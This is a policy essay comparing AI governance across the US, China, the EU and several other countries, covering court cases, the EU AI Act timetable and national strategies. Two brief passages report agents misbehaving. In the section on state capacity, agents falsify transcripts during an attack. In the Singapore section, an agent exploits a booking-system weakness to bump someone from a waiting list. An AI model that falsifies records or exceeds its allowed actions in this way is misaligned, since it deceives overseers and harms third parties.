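Claude is still barred from Pentagon work because the government needed to win only once. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military supplies during a conflict. That may be a sensible priority, but it means courts are likely to be slower to grant a company interim protection when it most needs it.

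On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now covers nearly every government contractor, and that the majority overlooked plain evidence of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Seventeen former security officials who served under presidents of both parties supported the company, pointing out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination. In November the government replied that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In California, the government's appeal against the March order has been on hold since April, pending the outcome in Washington.

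The two rulings would also matter if the developer in the release case had publicly attacked the officials who later blocked its model. Under Lin's approach, the government would have to prove that it would have blocked the model anyway, and its best evidence would be test results from before the dispute. An official following the D.C. Circuit would cite the developer's refusal of a particular condition and not mention its opinions. Either way, officials have good reason to write down their findings before they announce anything.

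The rulings are about a supplier's right to object, and neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or let it choose whom to kill. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. If one of them provides the software, no court has to approve the surveillance first. The people being watched would have to sue, and *Clapper* shows how hard it would be for them to get a hearing. The European cases went further than the American one on the government's own use of AI.

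### What happens without independent courts

Chinese courts can restrain companies that use AI. In 2019, law professor Guo Bing sued a Hangzhou wildlife park for making visitors scan their faces, and won compensation and the deletion of his data. But people in China have no comparable way to stop the police from buying face recognition to control protests.

The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied such purchases in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They matched 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts. Their argument has three steps:

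1. Unrest leads to purchases. In the quarter after an episode, local governments bought significantly more face recognition technology and the high-resolution cameras that go with it.
2. Purchases reduce unrest. Police might buy cameras where protest was about to fade anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Good weather produced less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.
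3. Purchases help the industry. Companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after they won a government contract, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Competitors without contracts did not measurably suffer.

Repression pays for innovation, which in turn makes repression cheaper. This challenges the belief that autocracies must choose between controlling their people and developing new technology.

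The study's weakest part is its count of protests, which relies on news reports. If police with better cameras also got better at keeping protests out of the news, the fall in unrest would look larger than it was. The count of software products is also a poor measure of their quality. The study has no Chinese cities with independent courts, so it cannot measure how much difference judges would make. Bridges's case suggests that judges would change the conditions of the purchases more than the number of purchases.

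### When a state needs fewer willing people

Courts may matter more as AI removes an older check on government. Rulers have always needed people to collect taxes, open letters and disperse crowds, and those people can refuse. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch 16 million people. In October that year, the authorities in Leipzig had thousands of armed men ready but did not use them against 70,000 demonstrators, and the regime fell within months. Software that reads every message would replace most of the informants, so the state would depend less on people who might refuse.

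In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier relate this danger to the narrow corridor, where state and society are each strong enough to check the other. They describe three ways in which artificial general intelligence could push a country out of it. First, in individual decisions, software takes over the discretion of a clerk who might have seen that a missing receipt was an honest mistake. Second, it changes how agencies are organised. Once a system handles most cases, its designers make the choices that thousands of officials used to make, and citizens may find nobody to argue with. Third, it affects democracy by changing how citizens tell the government what they want and how the government responds.

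Bullock and colleagues do not recommend keeping AI out of government. AI also strengthens private groups, so a state that went without it could become an "absent Leviathan", too weak to govern. They want technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with real human oversight, and rules that can adapt.

The benefits scandal is a serious objection to the first part of their argument. Officials at the Dutch tax authority had discretion, but for years they carried out a cruel rule, and hardly any of them refused. Software could have applied a fairer rule to every family on the day the rule was changed. Human officials protect people only if enough of them are willing to disobey, and most obey most of the time.

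Another objection is that software changes whose cooperation a government needs. A government that replaces 100,000 informants with a model depends on the company that trains it, the engineers who run it and the suppliers of its chips. One company's refusal can then matter more than that of a thousand clerks. Amodei had argued in January for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon was such a refusal. But it was fragile, because the government had other suppliers and a company cannot take back a model that the Pentagon has installed on its own systems.

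Software can also make the state easier to control, because a system can record every search and score, while an informant's motives leave no record. In the SyRI case the evidence existed, but the Hague court could not examine the system because the ministry withheld the model. Such records help only if judges can demand them, and they may be wrong, as they were when agents falsified transcripts during the Hugging Face attack.

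Winter and Bullock's proposal that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders would build some of the hesitation seen in Leipzig into the software. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that harder, because a company that trains a model to refuse an order may now be manipulating its product in the legal sense. The former officials warn in their brief, as reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Congress could settle this by listing the orders that government AI must refuse, such as an order to search Americans' messages without a warrant. The supplier would then be obeying the law instead of imposing its own policy, and a judge could check whether the refusal worked.

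## Whether rights can be protected by detailed rules in advance: the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, tries to protect people before AI harms them. It turns rights such as privacy and equal treatment into requirements that a product must meet before a company may sell it, as the EU already does for toys and lifts. Supporters expect this to prevent harms that courts would see too late. It is too early to know whether they are right, because in July 2026 EU legislators postponed the Act's main requirements to December 2027.

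### How the Act turns rights into product rules

The Act's rules for AI depend on how people use it. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, indiscriminate collection of face images and, with narrow exceptions, software that reads employees' emotions. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A larger number of "high-risk" uses, including those in hiring, credit, education, policing, migration and the courts, remain legal but are subject to detailed duties.

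Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate duties. All must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risks" must also test the models and reduce those risks. The AI Office sent these developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 companies received requests because they had not published a detailed summary of their training data or joined informal talks.

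Legislators can add a ban quickly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, prohibits AI that generates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after legislators adopted it. A company breaks it by selling a tool made to generate such material, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. Unlike Minnesota's ban, it lets people alter pictures of themselves.

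The Omnibus also changed the timetable for other rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) give the current dates:

| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, in force |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (fines a year later) | Unchanged, in force |
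| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, in force |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent | None | 2 December 2026, in force |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### A hiring tool, from design to market

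Suppose a company in Lyon wants to sell software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. If it launches after 2 December 2027, it will have to go through these steps:

1. Classification: recruitment is on the high-risk list. A company can sometimes escape the list by showing that its software only does a minor preparatory task, but not if the software profiles people, as a ranking does.
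2. Risks and data: the engineers look for ways the tool could harm applicants and check the training data for bias. If the data came from firms that mostly hired men, the tool may have learned to mark down a career break for childcare. To test for bias, the company may use sensitive data such as ethnicity under strict safeguards.
3. Design: the tool must keep logs, be accurate enough for its purpose and let a recruiter understand and overrule it.
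4. Documents: the company writes a technical file, instructions for employers and a quality management system, meaning its procedures for testing, changing and correcting the product.
5. Conformity assessment: the company checks its own work against the requirements, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark found on many European products and registers the tool in an EU database.
6. Use: the employer appoints a competent person to oversee the tool, and informs staff representatives and applicants.
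7. Monitoring: the company follows how the tool performs and reports serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights law. The national authority can demand the file, order a correction or withdrawal, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The fifth step is weaker than it sounds because, as the Future of Life Institute explains, the Act requires an outside assessment only for certain biometric systems and for products that already need one under other EU laws. Nobody outside the Lyon company has to examine the ranking tool before employers use it. The company therefore has reason to check the tool honestly only if it thinks an authority may inspect the file later.

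Some employers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the tool. It describes how and how often they will use the tool, whom it will affect and how it could harm them, who will supervise it, and how people can complain. The employer then notifies the national authority of the results. But this duty covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain ranking 100,000 applicants a year therefore need not write an assessment, although a city council ranking applicants for a clerk's job must. The Dutch tax authority would have had to write one for its benefits model, and having to consider who might be harmed could have exposed the model's use of nationality years earlier.

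The postponement also gave companies a way to avoid the rules. According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its maker later changes the design significantly. If the Lyon company launches in November 2027, it can avoid all seven steps as long as it makes no significant changes to the design. Tools intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same.

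### Late standards and missing authorities

The Act requires suitable data and appropriate accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to define what those words mean for a particular product. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards, and the Commission checks them against the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply.

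A standard can settle how to measure a problem more easily than how much of it to allow. Suppose the hiring tool recommends 25 of every 100 male applicants and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. A standard can require the company to calculate and record that difference, but EU law gives no general number for how large a difference equality permits. If an engineering committee sets a threshold, it in practice decides how far a right extends. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports criticism that the standard-setting process is opaque and that wealthy technology companies could capture it. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards are badly delayed.

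The standards have been late. Digital Policy Alert records that the first, on quality management, became usable under the Act only on 14 October 2026, more than two months after the original deadline for high-risk uses. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in mid-2026 and was due to be published in January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some standards could skip the final formal vote and that their committee would deal with outstanding comments in the next edition. This helps companies that need standards to follow now, but the first edition may contain mistakes that reviewers have already pointed out.

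National governments were late too. Each of the 27 member states had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries, according to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. In November six countries still had no authority and another ten had made only provisional decisions, the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Ευρώπη* (2026). Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, so the task was feasible. Funding and staffing an authority is harder than naming one. In PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing AI experts to companies that pay far more.

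The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late standards and authorities, which it says together made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also simplifies paperwork for smaller companies and puts the AI Office in charge of more products, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are not ready.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus merely bought time. From the other side, 31 organisations warned in a 2025 letter published by epicenter.works, a digital rights group, that every delay undermines people's rights. Delay was probably the lesser evil, because a company cannot sensibly build a product to a standard that does not exist. But governments caused much of the problem, and as a result job applicants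 will wait 16 months longer for protection.

### What a rejected person can demand today

Europeans already have some protection from automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. A computer alone can make a decision that seriously affects someone only if a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent justifies it. Even then, the person can normally ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made these rights much more useful.

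The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score because it did not have the formula. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise each company could have said the other was responsible, and the applicant would have had no remedy.

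In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held in February 2025 that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the credit firm had actually used their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

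A rejected job applicant can therefore act now, without waiting for 2027. She can ask the employer whether software ranked her and, if the ranking largely decided the outcome, how the software produced it. The employer normally has a month to answer. She can also ask for a human review, complain to a data protection authority, and sue for compensation. Equality law gives her another claim if the tool disadvantaged women.

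But if a recruiter reads every application and gives the ranking little weight, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply. The AI Act will help with some of these cases by giving people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributed to a human's decision. That right will mean little before the high-risk rules start. Lawsuits are also slow. The Court of Justice took about two years to decide the SCHUFA case and almost three to decide the Austrian one, and both then went back to national judges.

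Supporters of duties in advance have a good argument that lawsuits are not enough. As in Colorado, a woman whom the software marked down cannot see that it did the same to others. The company could find out in an afternoon by comparing the results for men and women, but only a rule ensures that it does. Lawsuits also have an advantage, since the SCHUFA ruling bound credit agencies across the EU without any new inspectors. The two methods work best together, because the documents that the Act requires would give a claimant evidence she cannot now obtain.

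### What the rules cost

No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so the available cost figures are estimates, and they vary widely. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected a company to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or roughly 5–9% of the price in total. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain products, or 14–24% of the same price.

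As with American state laws, fixed costs burden small companies most. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large firm spreading this over 20 products would pay about €10,000 to €17,000 for each, but the Lyon company has only one product. The real burden should be lower, because many firms already have such a system and the Omnibus now allows all small and medium-sized companies a simplified version.

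The Act cannot explain most of the gap between European and American investment in AI, though critics often use that gap against it. According to Stanford University figures quoted by 陈 (2026), in *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会*, private investors put $21 billion into AI in Europe in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some investors, but even if the Act had driven away a quarter of European investment, the total without it would have been $28 billion, about a tenth of the American figure. Britain, which the Act does not bind, attracted $4.5 billion in 2024, when the United States attracted $109.1 billion.

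Other causes are older than the Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States, and that its companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as US companies. Public funding has also been slow, though nothing in the Act prevents governments from approving budgets. 陈 reports that the EU's €30 billion plan for seven large AI data centres has been delayed twice, most recently because member states needed more time for their budget procedures.

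The GDPR offers a better test, because researchers can compare European and American companies before and after it took effect. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that investment in European technology start-ups fell relative to American ones. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms. Some of that reduction was intended, since the law requires companies to keep only the data they need. Still, these studies make it likely that the AI Act will also have a real cost, and that new companies will bear much of it.

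### Rules without systems

Risse offers a more careful version of the familiar complaint that Europe makes rules while others make technology. He argues that to serve human rights, a regime needs the practical ability to enforce rules, power over the technology itself, and a real commitment to rights. He calls this a trilemma because each of the largest regimes has at most two of the three. China lacks the commitment to rights, the United States lacks effective governance, and the EU lacks technological power. Risse thinks each could in principle acquire what it is missing, so the difficulty is political rather than logical.

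His criticism of the EU applies less to hiring tools than to frontier models. The Lyon company and the employers who buy its tool are in Europe, and an American competitor must follow the same rules to sell there. An authority does not need a European chip industry to check whether a hiring tool disadvantages women. But when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from organisations outside the United States, European law could not help hospitals that wanted it for defence, because the Act governs models that companies offer in the EU and does not require them to offer any. European alternatives are weak. According to 陈, the Berlin search company Ecosia, which supplies several public bodies, said in October that it would replace models from France's Mistral with better open ones.

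Risse proposes serious investment in European compute, models and data. CERRE, whose study had support from Amazon and Microsoft, advises the EU against trying to become a third digital empire. It recommends combining moderate regulation with competition law that spreads private power among more firms, and working with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. CERRE's approach is cheaper and probably more realistic, although competition law cannot make an American company share a model that its government wants to keep in the country.

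### Where the protection is thin

Risse reports that some critics find the Act too weak, especially on governments, because it still permits risky uses of AI in policing and migration, where people have the least power to complain. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Police and migration authorities must register their high-risk systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. The Act generally bans police from using live face recognition in public places but allows it for purposes such as finding a missing child or a suspect in a serious crime, usually with prior approval from a judge or independent authority.

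How well these limits protect people depends heavily on the government that enforces them, as Hungary showed. In 2025 it passed a law allowing face recognition at Pride events, which legal experts considered a breach of the Act, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. The national authority that should stop such a practice belongs to the same state. The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice, but a ruling would come too late for people who had already missed a march for fear of the cameras.

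Companies also face fewer claims from individuals than the fines might suggest. The Act lets anyone complain to the national authority but does not itself give victims a right to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made AI lawsuits easier to win. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. A borrower treated unfairly by a bank's software could benefit from one, but a job applicant probably does not count as a consumer. Giving trade unions and equality bodies the same right to sue would fill that gap, and their lawsuits would not depend on whether a national authority had enough engineers.

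## Countries that combine the three models

The EU can make American companies follow its rules because they want to sell to its 450 million people. Most governments have less leverage and few or no frontier developers at home, and they borrow methods from all three governance models. Examples include Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and India, which all depend heavily on foreign AI companies.

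### State capacity when the AI comes from abroad

A government that imports AI can't inspect a foreign company's training runs or order a pause. Its state capacity consists mainly of four other abilities:

- Adoption: factories, schools and public offices have to learn to use the technology well, whoever made it.
- Bargaining power: the government needs something the supplier wants, such as a large market, big public contracts or a scarce input. South Korea has the last of these in Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory for AI chips. Small countries can also act together. In September 2026 Singapore joined the EU and more than 20 countries in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.
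- Domestic compute: data centres at home can keep services running if a foreign provider cuts them off, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June 2026. They help only if the country also has a model to run on them, which usually means an open-weight one.
- Testing: Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argues that every country needs this, whether it builds, borrows or buys its models. Local testers also look for things that foreign ones may overlook. Singapore's AI Safety Institute checks whether a model's safeguards hold up in languages other than English.

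In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) reviews 72 works on digital sovereignty and related subjects, and asks what a government can do when a system it has bought turns out badly. For example, a welfare ministry that runs its payments on a foreign model in a domestic data centre needs staff who notice errors, an official with the authority to order a change, and another supplier who could take over. Switching may mean rewriting software, moving large datasets and retraining staff, so a ministry can have full legal control and still be unable to switch in practice. Tran chose the sources by judgment and kept no complete record of the search, so the review is more useful as a list of questions than as evidence about which countries do well.

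If the developer in the release case is American and the government is Canadian, Canada can't postpone the release. It can ask for early access, but the developer may refuse, or Washington may ask it to refuse, as reportedly happened to Britain in September. Canada can still warn its hospitals and pay for repairs if somebody gives it the list of flaws. Signing an agreement beforehand makes Canada more likely to get the list, but having a defence agency that can use it matters at least as much.

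### What each country takes from each model

| Country | State-led part | Experimental part | Rights part | Main institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | National AI plan, public supercomputers | Voluntary guidance, now under revision | Existing data protection law | AI Strategic Headquarters |
| South Korea | Public purchasing, plan for 260,000 AI chips | Grace period before fines | Rights over personal data and automated decisions | Science ministry, privacy commission |
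| Canada | Stake in an AI company, subsidised compute | Little beyond voluntary codes | Reasons and recourse in federal automated decisions | AI minister, Treasury Board |
| Singapore | National AI programme, public investment | Testing sandbox, guidance that officials keep updating | Little that is specific to AI | Media development authority, AI Safety Institute |
| India | Public compute portal | Voluntary guidelines, proposed incident database | Data protection law, in phases | Electronics and IT ministry |

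### Japan: a law that had to learn about refusal

Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since September 2025. It created a headquarters under the prime minister, which adopted a national plan that December. According to Just Security, the government fears failing to adopt AI more than it fears the technology. The act lets officials investigate companies, advise them and name those that fall short, but not fine them.

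After about a year, Japan's government has found that this voluntary approach has limits. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) reports that companies can choose whether to answer an investigation and that, according to a draft reform presented on 27 November, some did not cooperate. The reform would cover only highly capable services, including foreign ones, with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. These services would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and report serious harm. Officials would first recommend a correction, then order one if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. Companies would face a penalty only for disobeying that order or a demand for a report.

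The newspaper Nikkei put the maximum penalty at 100 million yen (about $627,000), although the official text gives no figure. OpenAI could easily afford that, so the order would probably work mainly by embarrassing the company in front of its Japanese customers. The bill should reach parliament in 2027. The government has not settled the reporting deadline or whether officials may inspect company premises. Japan's AI Safety Institute could do the technical work.

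Meanwhile, a government council has begun discussing which rules to relax for AI and self-driving vehicles, and its recommendations are expected around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The two approaches are compatible because a frontier model that helps hackers and a delivery robot on a quiet street call for different methods.

### South Korea: a broad law with small fines

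South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for industry with duties for companies, such as labelling some AI-generated content and, for certain foreign providers, appointing a representative in the country. It treats "high-impact" AI, used in sensitive fields such as health care, separately from "high-performance" AI, which it identifies partly by whether training took at least 10²⁶ operations. This computing threshold could become outdated, as the cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would have once DeepSeek found a cheaper training method.

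The act caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. The privacy commission can impose much larger fines. Since 11 September it has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its sales, instead of 3%, for a leak that affects more than 10 million people and results from intent or gross negligence, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to introduce strengthened penalties for large-scale data leaks* (2026). The commission can cut the fine by up to 40% if the company had invested in protection, which gives companies a reason to invest before a leak happens. These fines only punish leaks, however, so they don't help a person whom a program rejected on the basis of accurate, secure data.

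In South Korea, public bodies have had to give AI products priority when considering what to buy since July. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) also reports industry complaints about the criteria for high-impact AI. An official who must consider AI products first may not know whether a product is subject to the stricter duties for high-impact AI.

### Canada: strict with itself, generous to Cohere

Canada's strictest AI rules require its own agencies to explain automated decisions and let people challenge them. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an agency answers a questionnaire about each system that helps decide individual cases, and the answers determine which of four impact levels the system is assigned. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive is an internal government rule, not a statute, but someone who thinks an agency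 ignored it can ask a court to review the decision.

Canada's June 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, began with C$2.7 billion and adds a large state-led part. Critics called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The November budget supplied some of those details. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) lists 500 megawatts of computing capacity for Canadian companies and an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models. The government may promise to buy the capacity so that it gets built, then resell it to smaller firms, but it has not chosen the financial instruments.

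The budget also reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2026. Most of that increase must have come before the strategy, which was then five months old.

Imprint's *Federal Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation talks jobs and AI* (2026) explains that a federal fund pays 50% of a company's computing costs, or 80% if the provider is Canadian. A start-up would therefore pay C$50,000 whether a foreign provider charged C$100,000 or a Canadian provider charged C$250,000 for the same work, but the public would pay C$50,000 in the first case and C$200,000 in the second. Unless the fund checks prices, Canadian providers have little reason to compete on price.

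### Singapore: testing in place of commands

Singapore has no general AI statute. It publishes voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents in January 2026, and helps companies test their systems. On 14 October its media development authority released a starter kit for testing agents and announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

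Testers using the kit are meant to examine everything an agent does to reach its result. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports a real case much like the flight booking that Kapoor described. An agent in Australia, told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that the kit draws on more than 20 companies and on Singapore's assurance sandbox, and that officials will update it as methods improve. This is close to what Sabel and Zeitlin recommend, except that no company has to take part or publish its results. The kit is less than two months old, so nobody can yet know whether it prevents failures.

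On the same day, Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the government on evaluating its models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* adds that Singaporeans use Claude nearly six times as much as would be expected from the country's population. Heavy use gives Singapore more to gain from access to the company and more to lose from a dispute with it. Redress is the weak point for residents, because a job applicant rejected by a badly tested tool can't sue an employer merely for ignoring voluntary guidance.

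### India: public compute and voluntary guidelines

The state-led part of India's approach is the most concrete. Its public compute portal offered more than 38,000 AI chips by March 2026, so universities and start-ups can rent time on them without building a data centre. Even if every chip matched an Nvidia H100, together they would have less than half the computing power of Huawei's single site in Inner Mongolia. The portal is useful for research and for adapting models to Indian languages, but not for competing at the frontier.

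India's AI guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and propose an incident database and an AI safety institute. The rules for the data protection act came out the same month, and the main duties apply in phases. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was still the position in mid-August 2026. India has therefore done more so far to provide public compute than to protect the public, and the incident database would be a low-cost way to start closing the gap.

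### Three attempts to sort countries with data

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and public services. They compared the texts by meaning rather than by keywords, then grouped countries with similar profiles. The groups did not match the familiar blocs. China was with India, Japan and Singapore, the United States was with Britain, Bangladesh, Brazil and Sweden, and France and Germany were with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

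Scotland's strategy, which the same platform includes, balanced ethics and growth differently from China's, but the two gave almost equal weight to delivery, such as infrastructure and public services. This is not very surprising, since nearly every government promises better public services. The method doesn't measure whether a citizen could sue over a broken promise, and its results depend on which document is analysed. Antoine and Chalmers used the American action plan of 2025, and say that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States in a different position.

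Prabhakar and colleagues avoid that problem by examining all of a government's official AI documents at a fixed date. Their framework covers eight jurisdictions and has 25 criteria in five equally weighted categories. Evaluators score each detailed question from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), or leave it unscored if they can't tell whether a rule exists. The paper sets out the method and does not rank the countries. In its one worked example, on legal force, the EU and South Korea would get 5 and Singapore 2.

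A single total would mislead because it gives legal force so little weight. Legal force is one of at least four questions under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for at most 0.2 × 1/6 × 1/4, or about 0.8% of the total. The three-point gap between South Korea's statute and Singapore's guidance would therefore change the overall score by at most 0.025 points. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to start with the categories. They also admit that the framework favours whatever governments write down, and independent evaluators have not yet tested it on complete sets of documents.

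The third study asks why governments choose centralised or decentralised methods. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, gave eight countries a score between 0 and 1 for income, research capacity, ethical risk and decentralisation. To test whether strong research capacity goes with decentralised governance, they used this measure of consistency, where *x* is a country's research score and *y* its decentralisation score:

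consistency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x*

The result was 2.91/3.38, or 0.86, above their threshold of 0.8. They conclude that rich countries with strong research tend to decentralise, while those with weak research tend to centralise. One plausible reason is that governments step in when their companies can't lead.

Eight countries are too few to establish this. Singapore, with a research score of 0.52 and a decentralisation score of 0.18, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Without it, the figure would be 0.95. When Sun and Chen raised the threshold to 0.85, the finding about decentralised countries held only for those that also had high ethical risk.

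The study also rates China (0.97) as more decentralised than the United States (0.88), because the index counts local policies and open models. A city plan that copies Beijing's targets, as Chongqing's does, therefore counts as local initiative. Counting documents does not show who can refuse a policy, which is a good reason to examine that as well.

### Parts that support each other

A right to be given reasons for a decision can make a government stronger as well as more restrained. A Canadian agency that must explain an automated decision has to find out how the software works before buying it. If a foreign supplier refuses to provide the information, the official can truthfully reply that the law governing the contract leaves no choice, which is a better bargaining position than a polite request. The Dutch benefits scandal suggests what happens without such a right, since staff received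 a risk score that nobody had to explain to them.

Trials and rules also work well together when someone records the failures. Japan's voluntary law showed that some companies do not answer, and the draft reform addresses that problem. The law was not designed as an experiment and had no comparison group. Utah changed the terms of its sandbox in a similar way. Singapore's method produces more technical knowledge and Japan's produces more knowledge about compliance, so each country could borrow from the other.

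Accredited testers help a small state that can't hire hundreds of engineers. A ministry choosing a supplier, an insurer setting a price or a judge hearing a claim could use their reports. As with hired verifiers, the government would still need a few experts of its own to catch lenient testers.

### Parts that conflict

A government can't easily back a national champion and also regulate it neutrally. Canada's government now holds shares in Cohere, so it gains if the company does well. If its AI Safety Institute found a serious flaw in a Cohere model a week before a large federal tender, publishing the finding would reduce the value of the public's shares. Outsiders can't judge how strong the temptation to withhold it would be, because the minister, Evan Solomon, has declined to disclose the terms of the investment, according to BetaKit's *Q&A*.

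Solomon also speaks for the safety side. On 3 December he announced C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence, days after an apparent AI-enabled attack on federal systems, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The sum adds to the institute's other funding, but it is one eight-hundredth of the maximum for Cohere.

Singapore has a milder conflict of interest, since its sovereign wealth fund GIC is a major investor in Anthropic, whose models the state will help to evaluate. The usual remedy is to put the shares and the inspectors under different ministers and give the inspectors a legal right to publish their findings. Canada has not yet named an authority to oversee private companies' AI, so it could still adopt both measures easily.

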